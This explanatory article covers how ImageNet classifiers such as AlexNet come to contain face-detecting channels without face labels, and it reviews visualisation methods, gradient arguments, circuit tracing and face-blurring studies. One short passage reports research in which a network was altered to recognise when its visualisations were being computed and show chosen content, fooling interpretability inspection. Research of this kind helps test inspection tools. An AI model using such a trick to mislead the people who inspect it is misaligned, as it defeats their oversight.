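# How ImageNet-trained convolutional networks detect faces and other parts they have no label for

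## The network, its labels and the face channel

A convolutional neural network is a kind of program for recognising images. Its first layer computes a set of numbers from the pixels of a photograph, each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer of an image classifier gives one score for each class in a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's millions of weights until the scores agree as well as possible with the labels that people have attached to a large collection of photographs. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

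Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, described a tool that displays a network's activations while a webcam feeds it live video. They tried it on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In the last convolutional layer, they found a channel that responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, although none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is "face". They also saw that activations in the network's last three layers fluctuated with camera noise, while detectors like this one stayed steady. They reported both observations without measurements, and many later studies bear on them.

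### From pixels to class scores

The network was nearly identical to AlexNet, the classifier with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and which later designs have long since outperformed. Yosinski and colleagues trained it with the software package Caffe and adopted Caffe's small change to the order of operations. An example notebook for Caffe's own version of the network lists the size of every layer, so one can follow an image through it in detail.

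The input is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, minus the average of the training images. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, one for each colour value in a small patch of the image. The network multiplies each weight by its matching value, sums the products and adds a constant (the bias). It repeats this every four pixels across and down, which gives a grid of 55 by 55 sums for each filter. Rectification (ReLU, for rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero, so a positive number remains only where the patch matches the filter well enough.

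A *channel* is the output of one filter, computed at every position. Its *activation map* is the grid of values it takes for one image. Papers in this field also use the terms filter, unit, neuron and feature map, often for the same thing.

Max pooling then shrinks each map from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27 by keeping only the largest value in each three-by-three window, with the windows two positions apart. This also makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. A normalisation step scales each value relative to those of other channels at the same position.

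From conv2 onward a filter no longer takes colours as its input but the channels of the layer below. The value of channel k at position p is

a_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u) · h_c(p + u)),

where h_c is the map of channel c in the layer below, u runs over the few positions that the filter covers, w_k holds the filter's weights and b_k is its bias. A conv5 filter covers three by three positions in 192 of the 384 channels of conv4, which makes 1,728 weights. It covers only half of the channels because AlexNet's designers had split the network across two graphics processors, and Caffe's version kept the split.

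| Layer | Input to each filter or unit | Output | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 × 11 pixels, 3 colours | 96 channels of 55 × 55 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 5 × 5 positions, 48 channels | 256 channels of 27 × 27 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 3 × 3 positions, 256 channels | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | none |
| conv4 | 3 × 3 positions, 192 channels | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | none |
| conv5 | 3 × 3 positions, 192 channels | 256 channels of 13 × 13 | 6 × 6 |
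| fc6 | all 9,216 pooled conv5 values | 4,096 values | none |
| fc7 | all 4,096 fc6 values | 4,096 values | none |
| fc8 | all 4,096 fc7 values | 1,000 class scores | none |

Filter sizes and step widths combine across layers, so a single value in a conv5 map depends on a window of 163 by 163 pixels, about half of the image's area. The neighbouring value depends on a window shifted by 16 pixels. The window is large enough to contain a whole face, and the shift is small enough that the map still shows roughly where the face is.

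The last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, meaning that every unit has a weight for every value in the layer below. These layers have no spatial arrangement and hold about 58.6 million of the network's 61 million weights. A softmax turns the 1,000 scores z of fc8 into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Only one path runs from the pixels to the scores, as Yosinski and colleagues pointed out, so any information the classifier uses must pass through the 43,264 values of conv5.

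### A label set without a face class

The 1,000 classes are those of the 2012 ImageNet competition, whose training set has about 1.3 million images. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) lists three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Some papers describe the label set as having none. Each of the three names a whole person in a role, and no class names a face or any other part of the body.

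Faces are common in ImageNet photographs even though they have no label. Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition face detector over 1,431,093 ImageNet images (somewhat more than the training set alone) and had crowdworkers correct the boxes it drew. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. The share of images with a face varies widely between classes. It is 97.5% for bridegroom and 0.1% for rock beauty, a saltwater fish. It is more than half in 106 classes, and exceeds 90% for volleyball and military uniform, although neither is a class for people. Among broader groups, faces appear in 59% of clothing images, 48% of musical instrument images and 35% of wheeled vehicle images, but in less than 2% of bird and insect images. Whether a photograph contains a face therefore carries some information about its label.

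The count leaves out animal faces. There must be very many of these, because a large share of the labels are for whole animals, such as lion, lynx, cheetah, gorilla, Egyptian cat and many dog breeds. A photograph labeled "lion" will often show the lion's face, but the label doesn't identify the face or its position. Yang and colleagues treated a box around an animal's face as an error. Amazon's detector made 32 of these errors on a sample of 50 gorilla images and 20 on 50 images of Bernese mountain dogs, which crowdworkers then reduced to 7 and 3. Since a commercial detector of human faces also responded to animal faces, it is less surprising that a channel in an ImageNet classifier does.

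### What the webcam showed

The tool draws each channel of a chosen layer as a small greyscale image. Conv5, for example, appears as 256 squares of 13 by 13 values. The images update as the camera's view changes, so a user can hold things up, cover them, move closer or turn away, and see which squares change.

Channel 151 of conv5 (conv5_151) became active over faces. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to the face of a cat in front of the camera and to the faces of lions in a photograph. Yosinski and colleagues described it as robust to changes in scale, pose, lighting and context, which they judged by changing the scene or loading other pictures. Another channel, conv5_111, also responded strongly to the cat, and its nine strongest training images were all of cats. The two classes to which the network gave the highest probability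 for the cat picture were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard".

Other channels in conv4 and conv5 seemed to detect text, flowers and fruit. Text also has no class of its own. One could also find conv5 channels for shoulders by moving in front of the camera. Yosinski and colleagues thought that such detectors arise because the parts provide partial information that is useful for choosing a class later. They also conceded that not every channel corresponded to a natural part. For example, conv5_2 responded to both dog faces and flowers.

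Yosinski and colleagues found that the last three layers were sensitive to small changes in the input. For photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network was often right, with a probability near 1 for the correct class. A webcam view of a person in a room usually contains nothing from the 1,000 classes, and here no class got a high probability, as one would hope. But the low probabilities varied considerably with tiny changes in the input, often just camera noise, although the researchers had expected them to stay constant. Plots of fc6 and fc7 showed a similar sensitivity. The researchers thought much of the computation in the lower layers, especially conv5, was more robust, but they did not test why.

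All of this was observed by eye. The paper gives no figure for how much conv5_151 changes when a face turns or the light drops, or for how much fc6 changes under camera noise. The evidence also differs between layers. In conv5, certain channels, picked because they were easy to interpret, keep responding to a part as it moves, while in the last three layers whole sets of values change although the scene does not. A fair test would apply the same disturbance to both and measure the changes on a common scale.

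An earlier experiment also suggests that "the last layers are unstable" is too broad a reading of the webcam observation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) shifted, rotated and rescaled five photographs in small steps and plotted how far the feature vectors moved in a network much like AlexNet. The first layer's features changed dramatically, while those of the seventh layer, which corresponds to fc7, changed much less. The output was stable under shifts and rescaling, but generally not under rotation. This does not contradict the webcam observation, because the photographs contained objects the network had learned to classify and had no added camera noise.

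### Ways of reading a channel

The label "face channel" for conv5_151 is an interpretation of a grid of numbers. The 2015 tool offered several aids to interpretation next to the live maps, each with its own limitations.

The simplest way to study a channel is to run the whole training set through the network and look at the images, usually nine, that excite the channel most. These are real photographs that the channel certainly responds to, but nine images out of more than a million show only a small part of its behaviour. For conv5_151, they would have suggested a detector of human faces and given no sign that the channel also responds to cats and lions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, three of the 2015 authors, list further problems in their 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The dataset may lack images that would excite the channel in an informative way.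 And if the top image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the channel responds to the bird or the branch.

#### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus devised deconvolution to deal with that ambiguity. It projects an activation back onto the pixels that produced it. The network first processes the image as usual, and the method records which position held the largest value in each pooling window. One then picks the activation of interest, sets all others in its layer to zero, and works downward. At each pooling layer, the values go back to the recorded positions. Rectification removes negative values. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, then spread the values over the layer below. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a picture of the structures that supposedly drove the activation. In one case, the nine image patches that activated a channel most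 strongly seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background of each.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that deconvolution is equivalent to computing the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, except at the rectification layers. There, the gradient passes back only where the layer's original input was positive, while deconvolution passes a value back only where that value is positive. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argued that deconvolution and a related method, guided backpropagation, essentially recover part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decisions. That would explain why their pictures are easier to recognise than plain gradients but depend less on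 the chosen class. If Nie and colleagues are right, a crisp face in the deconvolved picture for conv5_151 is weak evidence that the channel detects faces, because the input image contained a face.

Zeiler and Fergus used a better check: they changed the image. They slid a grey square over photographs and recorded, for each position of the square, the total activity of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvolved picture. In one photograph the strongest channel responded to people's faces, although the class score depended mainly on a dog. In another it responded to the lettering on a car, while the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus had therefore found detectors for faces and text in an ImageNet network two years before conv5_151 was reported, and had tested what they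 responded to, though only on single examples.

#### Images optimised to excite a channel

The remaining method, activation maximisation, needs no photographs at all. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. One starts from a random image, keeps the network's weights fixed, and changes the pixels step by step so that the chosen activation rises. In the form that Yosinski and colleagues used, each step is

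x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where x is the image, a is the activation, and η is the step size. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased. The operator r, the regulariser, pulls the image a little way back towards something that looks natural.

Without r, the method tends to raise the activation but fill the image with extreme pixel values and fine-grained patterns that no person can recognise. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested a cause for the fine patterns. In conv1, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. Later layers may have to give the weaker signals larger weights to make use of both, and those weights would then amplify fine patterns when the gradient travels back to the pixels.

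They tried four regularisers:

- L2 decay multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below one, which holds down extremes.
- Gaussian blur, applied every few steps, removes fine patterns.
- A third operator sets pixels with small values to zero, so that the background does not fill up.
- The last does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation, estimated as the product of pixel value and gradient summed over the three colours.

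The researchers then tried 300 randomly chosen combinations of settings and kept four whose images they found recognisable. For the example images from all eight layers, they used a decay of 0.0001 and a blur of width 1 every fourth step, with no clipping.

Optimised images can show features that are missing from the photographs that activate a channel most strongly, such as traces of flowers for the dog-face channel conv5_2, but they can also miss some of what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues hoped that runs from different random starts would show the full range. The 2019 survey reports that such runs often converge on similar images. It gives the face channel, which responds to human and lion faces, as an example of a unit whose distinct kinds of preferred input one would want to recover separately. Nguyen and colleagues also note that raising one activation can raise others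 in the same layer even further, so an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala" as well. People also chose the regularisers for how the results look, so some of what appears in an image comes from the regularisers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this criticism of hand-designed regularisers in general.

### How far to trust optimised images

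*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well optimised images and real photographs help people predict what excites a channel. The experiments used Inception V1, a later ImageNet classifier, and a more refined optimisation method by Olah and colleagues. Participants saw either optimised or real reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with optimised images and 92 ± 2% with real photographs, against 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did only slightly, and not significantly, better on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones. The first experiment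 had just ten participants, but a second with 23 replicated the result.

So optimised images carry information, though less than a plain set of strong examples. The scores are also close to a best case, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. Borowski and colleagues point out that these extremes can leave out features, since one that produces, say, 70% of the maximum activation may never appear in an image that produces the maximum.

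Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) were more critical in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show anything. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguished photographs from images under optimisation and switched between two behaviours accordingly. This let them choose what the visualisations of the last layer showed, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

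Sabotage is unlikely to be a problem for conv5_151, so the check that Geirhos and colleagues ran on an unaltered network is more relevant. If an optimised image for a class explains how the network handles photographs of that class, the two should activate similar units as they pass through the layers. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations layer by layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose in the last third. The check used last-layer units, whose classes are known, so it doesn't show how well an optimised image would explain a channel in the middle of a network.

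Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other responses. Take any rule that predicts a unit's response to other images from the inputs that excite it most and least and the activation values for both. For any neural network unit, there is another unit with exactly the same extremes on which the rule errs somewhere by at least half of the unit's range. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. The 82% in the experiment with people suggests that trained channels are often more predictable than this worst case. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and always together with real images.

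Researchers still use activation maximisation. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that a second, smaller network has extracted from a classifier, still with penalties on large pixel values and roughness. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model of human brain responses and reports a caution that applies here too. Among several runs for the brain's face area, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the optimised images drove the model beyond anything natural input produces.

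These doubts only slightly weaken the evidence about conv5_151, because its responses to people, the cat and the lions came from real images that the network processed normally. The weakness of the 2015 evidence is that Yosinski and colleagues did not test the channel on a set of images with known faces and count how many faces it missed or how often it responded to something else.

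## How training on class labels produces a face channel

Training rewards a channel only for improving the guess at the class, not for finding faces. Yosinski and colleagues thought this was enough to produce a face channel, since a face gives partial information about the class. They did not test this explanation, but the rule that adjusts the weights is simple enough that we can work out how the process would operate.

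### How a label reaches conv5

Training lowers a number called the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image of class t has L = −ln p_t, where p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is zero for a certain and correct answer and grows as p_t shrinks. Substituting the softmax formula gives L = −s_t + ln Σ_j exp(s_j), where s_j is the score of class j. The derivative with respect to any one score is then

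∂L/∂s_c = p_c − y_c,

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. In an untrained network with 1,000 classes, every probability is about 0.001. A photograph labelled "lion" therefore gives −0.999 for the lion score and 0.001 for each of the others, which means that the loss falls quickly if the lion score rises.

Now let a be the value of one conv5 channel at one position. Changing it alters the scores of many classes at once, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

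∂L/∂a = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ∂s_c/∂a.

The first factor is the network's current error on class c, and the second is the channel's influence on that class's score. For features in the layer just before the scores, the influence is a weight, because each class score is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022, *Spurious Features Everywhere*). A conv5 channel affects the score through fc6, fc7 and fc8, so its influence also depends on which units in fc6 and fc7 are active for the image.

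The gradient for one of the filter's 1,728 weights is ∂L/∂a times the input value that weight multiplies, summed over all positions where the channel is active. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. If a higher activation would have lowered the loss, the weights on active inputs increase, and the filter responds more strongly the next time the same pattern appears. The update contains no term for faces, but every class whose score depends on the channel affects its weights, so many classes can strengthen the filter's response to a pattern they share.

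### Why a face detector lowers the loss

Take an invented case with two equally common classes, "bow tie" and "desk". A face appears in 80% of the bow tie images and 10% of the desk images. Out of 100 images, that gives:

| | Bow tie images | Desk images | Probability of bow tie | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 40 | 5 | 89% | 0.349 |
| No face visible | 10 | 45 | 18% | 0.474 |

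Without any information from the image, a network can do no better than assign each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it can detect only whether there is a face, it should assign bow tie a probability of 89% when there is one and 18% when there isn't. The expected loss is then 0.45 × 0.349 + 0.55 × 0.474, or about 0.418 nats. Detecting faces therefore reduces the loss by 40%, although neither class is labeled as a face.

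Gradient descent can find this improvement by itself. Suppose a channel has the value 1 when a face is visible and 0 otherwise, and v is its weight to the bow tie score. At the start, v is zero and the network gives each class a probability of 50%. Each of the 40 bow tie images with a face contributes −0.5 to the gradient for v, and each of the five desk images with a face contributes +0.5. The average over the 100 images is −0.175, and because it is negative, gradient descent raises v. It stops rising once the network gives bow tie a probability of 8/9 on images with a face, because 40 × (−1/9) + 5 × (8/9) = 0. If a white wall appeared in half of the images of each class, its contributions would cancel from the start, and a wall channel would gain no weight.

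Once v is above zero, the filter starts to change too. Training on bow tie images pushes the channel's activation up, and training on desk images pushes it down. Face patterns occur in 40 of the bow tie images and five of the desk images, so on balance the filter's weights move towards face patterns. A filter that starts with a slight preference for faces can therefore develop a strong one.

By the same argument, training favours a bow tie detector even more, since nearly every bow tie image contains a bow tie. If other channels already let the network give the correct class a probability of 99%, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the gradient strengthening the face channel is fifty times weaker. So a face detector can help the network classify images, but a network with better evidence may not need one.

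Faces, however, are larger than bow ties and probably easier to detect. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) found this kind of substitution in classifiers for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labelled objects per image. When a small or difficult object such as a skateboard often appeared with an easier one such as a person, the classifiers tended to rely too much on the easier one. A face channel can also serve many classes, which matters because conv5 has only 256 channels for 1,000 classes and can't give each class its own detector.

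### Object detectors from scene labels

Changing the labels and seeing whether the features change with them is a better test of a feature's usefulness than judging it after finding it in a trained network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) came close to this test in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, and Yosinski and colleagues cited their result as a similar effect. They compared two networks of AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs from the Places database. Each Places photograph had one of 205 scene labels, such as bedroom or art gallery, and the training included no object labels. The Places network named the right scene for 50.0% of test images.

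To find out what the scene scores depended on, Zhou and colleagues simplified photographs that the network had classified correctly. They used images in which people had outlined the objects, and repeatedly removed the segment whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, but a wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstores. So the network did use objects as partial information about the scene.

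They then looked for the channels that carried this information. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different patch of 11 by 11 pixels in each copy. For conv5 after pooling, the region where covering a patch changed the activation a lot was on average 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the ImageNet network, much smaller than the 195 pixels that the layout of the layers would allow.

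Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the 60 image regions that activated each channel most strongly. They named what the regions had in common and marked those that did not fit. Precision was the share that fit, and about 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among the 256 channels of pooled conv5 in the scene network, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp channel preferred a particular type of lamp, and the people channels differed in the size or activity of the people they detected. Another 115 did not detect objects.

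In the ImageNet network, 15 channels detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. It also had more channels for object parts than the scene network did, with the largest share around conv4. Scene labels seem to favour detectors for objects, while object labels favour detectors for both objects and their parts. The scene network's nine people channels are especially similar to the face channel, since they also detect something that no training label names.

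The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the photographs differed too. Pictures of whole rooms and streets contain more objects than pictures centred on one animal. The precision figures also come only from the strongest responses, so they don't show how many lamps or people a channel missed. But usefulness predicted which objects got detectors better than frequency did. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) similarly concluded, from AlexNets trained for different tasks, that the networks seemed to learn parts to the degree that the task required.

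Zhou and colleagues also measured where in the network the two training tasks led to different results. They ran about 200,000 photographs, half of objects (from ImageNet) and half of scenes, through both networks and picked the 100 that activated each layer most. After the second pooling step, object photographs made up 55% of these in the ImageNet network and 47% in the scene network. In fc7 the figures were 78% and 24%. The early layers of both networks were activated most by similar images. The networks differed clearly from conv4 onward, where Yosinski and colleagues found their part detectors.

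### How earlier layers assemble a head

A conv5 filter only combines conv4 channels, so a face channel needs earlier channels that already respond to something face-like. The last step can then be simple, as an invented example shows. Suppose conv4 has channels for eyes, noses and mouths, each with the value 1 where its part appears. A conv5 filter has a weight of 1 for an eye at the upper left, an eye at the upper right, a nose in the centre and a mouth below, and a bias of −2. With n of these parts in place, its output is max(0, n − 2). A complete face gives 2, a face with a covered mouth gives 1, and a single eye gives 0. A cat's face also gives 1 if its eyes and nose are in place but the mouth channel doesn't respond to its mouth.

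*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights of InceptionV1 for real constructions of this kind, which it calls circuits. Its simplest example is curve detection. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid in which the large positive values lie along a curve, so the later channel responds to short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the response. Early curve and circle detectors also combine into detectors for small circles and eyes, and simple fur textures combine into detectors for fur that parts in a certain direction.

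Detecting a head takes more steps. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, in which eyes, snout, fur and tongue contribute to detecting the head. Over three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later channels take input from both, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. A channel for a head with a neck responds to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck.

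Olah and colleagues were surprised that the trained network used a more orderly method than adding up eyes, fur and snouts anywhere in the window. They also noted more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. A network would devote so many channels to detecting heads because ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred kinds of dog, and heads help to tell them apart.

The circuit also suggests that a face channel could become robust to pose by combining separate detectors for different views. Yosinski and colleagues reported this robustness for conv5_151, but the explanation remains an inference. The traced circuit is for dogs, in a network with many more layers than AlexNet, and Olah and colleagues still planned to test their account of it by editing the weights. They described their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. They had found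 curve detectors in AlexNet too, but did not show a matching head circuit there.

#### Later circuit work

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and later researchers have automated much of it. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set one channel to zero and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer drops. They keep a connection only if the drop is large and the two channels respond most strongly to many of the same images. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, a later ImageNet network, including some for flags, a clock and the sky in the background. Because the method removes one channel at a time, it can miss effects that depend on several channels together.

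*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) groups image regions with similar activations in each layer, then measures how much a group in one layer contributes to a group in a later one. In VGG16, another ImageNet network, wheels and patches of asphalt combined into "wheel on the road", which contributed to the class "tow truck". An intermediate feature can therefore include an object's surroundings as well as its parts.

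Single channels also don't show every feature a layer represents. Olah and colleagues described families of curve detectors that together cover all orientations, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found gaps in the orientations that individual neurons cover. It found curve detectors for some of these gaps using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

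Much recent work of this kind concerns vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a feature that responds to the foreheads of various animals, despite their different appearances. It also traced a curve detector, much like the one in InceptionV1, back to line detectors and colour contrasts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) automates the search for a set of connections in these networks that is sufficient for a given task. Of these results, the forehead feature most resembles the face channel, since it responds to an unlabelled part across species.

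### Parts of the object and things beside it

Faces can help a network predict ImageNet labels in two ways. A lion's face is part of the lion, so wherever it appears, the label "lion" is correct. A human face usually helps only because it tends to appear with the labelled object, such as a bow tie or a volleyball. In both cases, activation on the face lowers the loss, so gradient descent reinforces it regardless of why the face helps.

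Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make the same distinction between core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious features, which tend to occur with it. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they selected the five features in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score, measured as average activation times weight. Crowdworkers looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, such as fingers for the class "band aid", and 93 of the classes had at least one spurious feature. Singla and Feizi favoured classes with very high or very low accuracy,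 so the 14% may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

Neuhaus and colleagues screened all 1,000 classes with a different method and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. One was the bird feeder in hummingbird images, which is visible in about 15% of the training images for that class and partly visible in another 15%. Four ImageNet networks classified photographs of a feeder without a bird as "hummingbird", and photographs of bees on a feeder could also get that label. An accompanying object can therefore be enough on its own to determine the predicted class. When several classes share such an object, the network tends to associate it with the class where it appears most often, as in the bow tie example.

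Conv5_151 also responds to cats and lions, but its nine strongest training images all show humans. If animal labels alone had shaped it, one would expect some animals among the nine, since many of the classes are animals. The network also had separate channels for cats (conv5_111) and dog faces (conv5_2). This suggests that human faces, and so accompaniment, were the main influence on conv5_151.

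The response to cats and lions could then be a side effect. A filter for two eyes above a nose will also respond to some animal faces, and training would remove that response only if it raised the loss. The response does not necessarily raise the loss, because later layers can use conv5_111 to recognise that the face belongs to a cat. Alternatively, both human and animal faces may have shaped the channel. The sum over classes can include pushes from both "lion" and "bow tie", which reinforce each other wherever human and animal faces activate the same conv4 channels.

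Nine images are weak evidence for choosing between these accounts. The strongest activations do not show which classes contributed most during training, and human portraits might simply be larger in the frame or more uniform than animal ones. A channel's response to both human and animal faces also does not prove that the faces share a pattern. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and found no common feature that would explain it. For conv5_151, one could record the terms (p_c − y_c) ∂s_c/∂a for each class during training and add them up separately for animals and for everything else. One could also obscure the human faces in the training images and train again. A general face channel should still form if animal labels are enough to produce it.

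## What happens when faces are removed from the training images

To protect the privacy of people in ImageNet's photographs, Yang and colleagues blurred the faces they found and measured how much accuracy networks lose when trained on the blurred images. Other researchers then looked for face detectors inside such networks. Removing every photograph that contains a face is a stricter test, and examining an untrained network is stricter still.

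### Blurring the faces

Yang and colleagues made two versions of the dataset by altering the 243,198 images with faces. In one version they blurred each face, with a soft transition to its surroundings. In the other they covered each face with a grey box in the average colour of the training images. They trained 15 network designs three times on each version and on the original, and tested each network on images treated the same way as its training images.

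Average top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class has the highest score, fell from 70.0% to 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with covered ones. Average top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right class is among the five highest scores, fell from 89.1% to 88.6% with blurring and 88.4% with covering. AlexNet lost only 0.2 points of top-1 accuracy with blurring. These average losses fit the usual summary of less than 1%, but two of the designs lost 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy when faces were covered.

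A few classes lost far more. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy by 8.9 points for harmonica, 8.7 for mask and 6.0 for snorkel. People hold or wear these objects against the face, and face boxes cover 25% to 31% of the object's area in these classes, so the blur also hides part of the object. These losses therefore don't show that the networks used the face as a clue. More generally, the average top-5 loss rose from 0.3 points in classes where the blur covered less than 1% of the image to 4.0 points where it covered at least 8%.

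Changes in top-1 accuracy for single classes can be misleading. Accuracy fell 12.8 points for Eskimo dog and rose 16.9 points for Siberian husky, although most photographs of either breed show no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred images happened to choose husky more often. Average precision barely changed for either class.

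The small overall drop in accuracy fits the earlier point that a face detector adds little when a network has better evidence for the class. But we can't tell from accuracy whether the retrained networks still have face channels. They might have lost these channels and used other features instead, or kept them despite the blur.

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, looked inside the networks to find out. Their method, MILAN, writes a short description of each channel (they call it a neuron). It collects the 15 images that activate the channel most and marks the regions where the activation is in its top 1%. A captioning model, trained on people's descriptions of such regions for about 20,000 neurons, then proposes descriptions d for the set of regions E. MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

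log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that would suit almost any neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues applied this method to some of the convolutional channels in 12 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on images with blurred faces, and to the same channels in 12 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. They inspected every channel whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and found 213 selective for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces, a third fewer.

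The images in this inspection were not blurred, so the 142 neurons were responding to sharp human faces, which their networks had rarely seen in training. The blurring of the training images had missed a few faces, including five that crowdworkers overlooked in 50 volleyball images. Some of the neurons seemed to respond more to the faces of women or of Asian people.

However, the comparison counts neurons without measuring how selective they are. A neuron that responds only to faces and one that responds slightly more to faces than to dogs could both be among the 142. The search also misses any face neuron whose description lacks the five words. The inspection relied on each neuron's strongest responses. The ordinary networks came from the software library torchvision, so training differences other than the blur may have contributed to the gap.

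A network could also still learn something face-like from the blurred images. The rest of the human head remained visible, including its outline, hair and position above the shoulders, and Yang and colleagues mostly left animal faces sharp.

### Removing every photograph with a face

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed entire photographs. A face-detection program first screened the 1,281,167 training images of the 2012 competition. Two people then looked for faces of humans or other primates, including incomplete and upside-down ones, and for human-like figures in art, cartoons and objects. Xu and colleagues removed any image in which either person saw one, then dropped every class with fewer than 640 images left. They trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 classes.

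The list included no animal faces except those of primates. The network could still train on lions, cats and dogs, although the face-detection program may have removed some of their photographs by mistake. The screening was broad and led to the loss of 264 classes, whereas Yang and colleagues found 106 classes in which more than half of the images contained human faces.

Xu and colleagues looked for face channels by showing the network images from 204 object categories and one face category, and averaging each conv5 channel's activation over the whole map. They counted a channel as face-selective if its average was significantly higher for faces than for the next-highest category, and measured its selectivity as the ratio of these two averages.

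Two of the 256 channels in the face-deprived network passed, compared with four in an ordinary AlexNet. The deprived network's two channels had ratios of 1.22 and 1.36, an average of 1.29, so they responded only about 30% more strongly to faces than to some kind of object. The ratios in the ordinary network ranged from 1.43 to 6.66 and averaged 3.63.

A second measure, lifetime sparseness, takes all categories into account. With r_i as the channel's average activation for category i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and n as the number of categories, it is

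S = (Σ r_i / n)² / (Σ r_i² / n).

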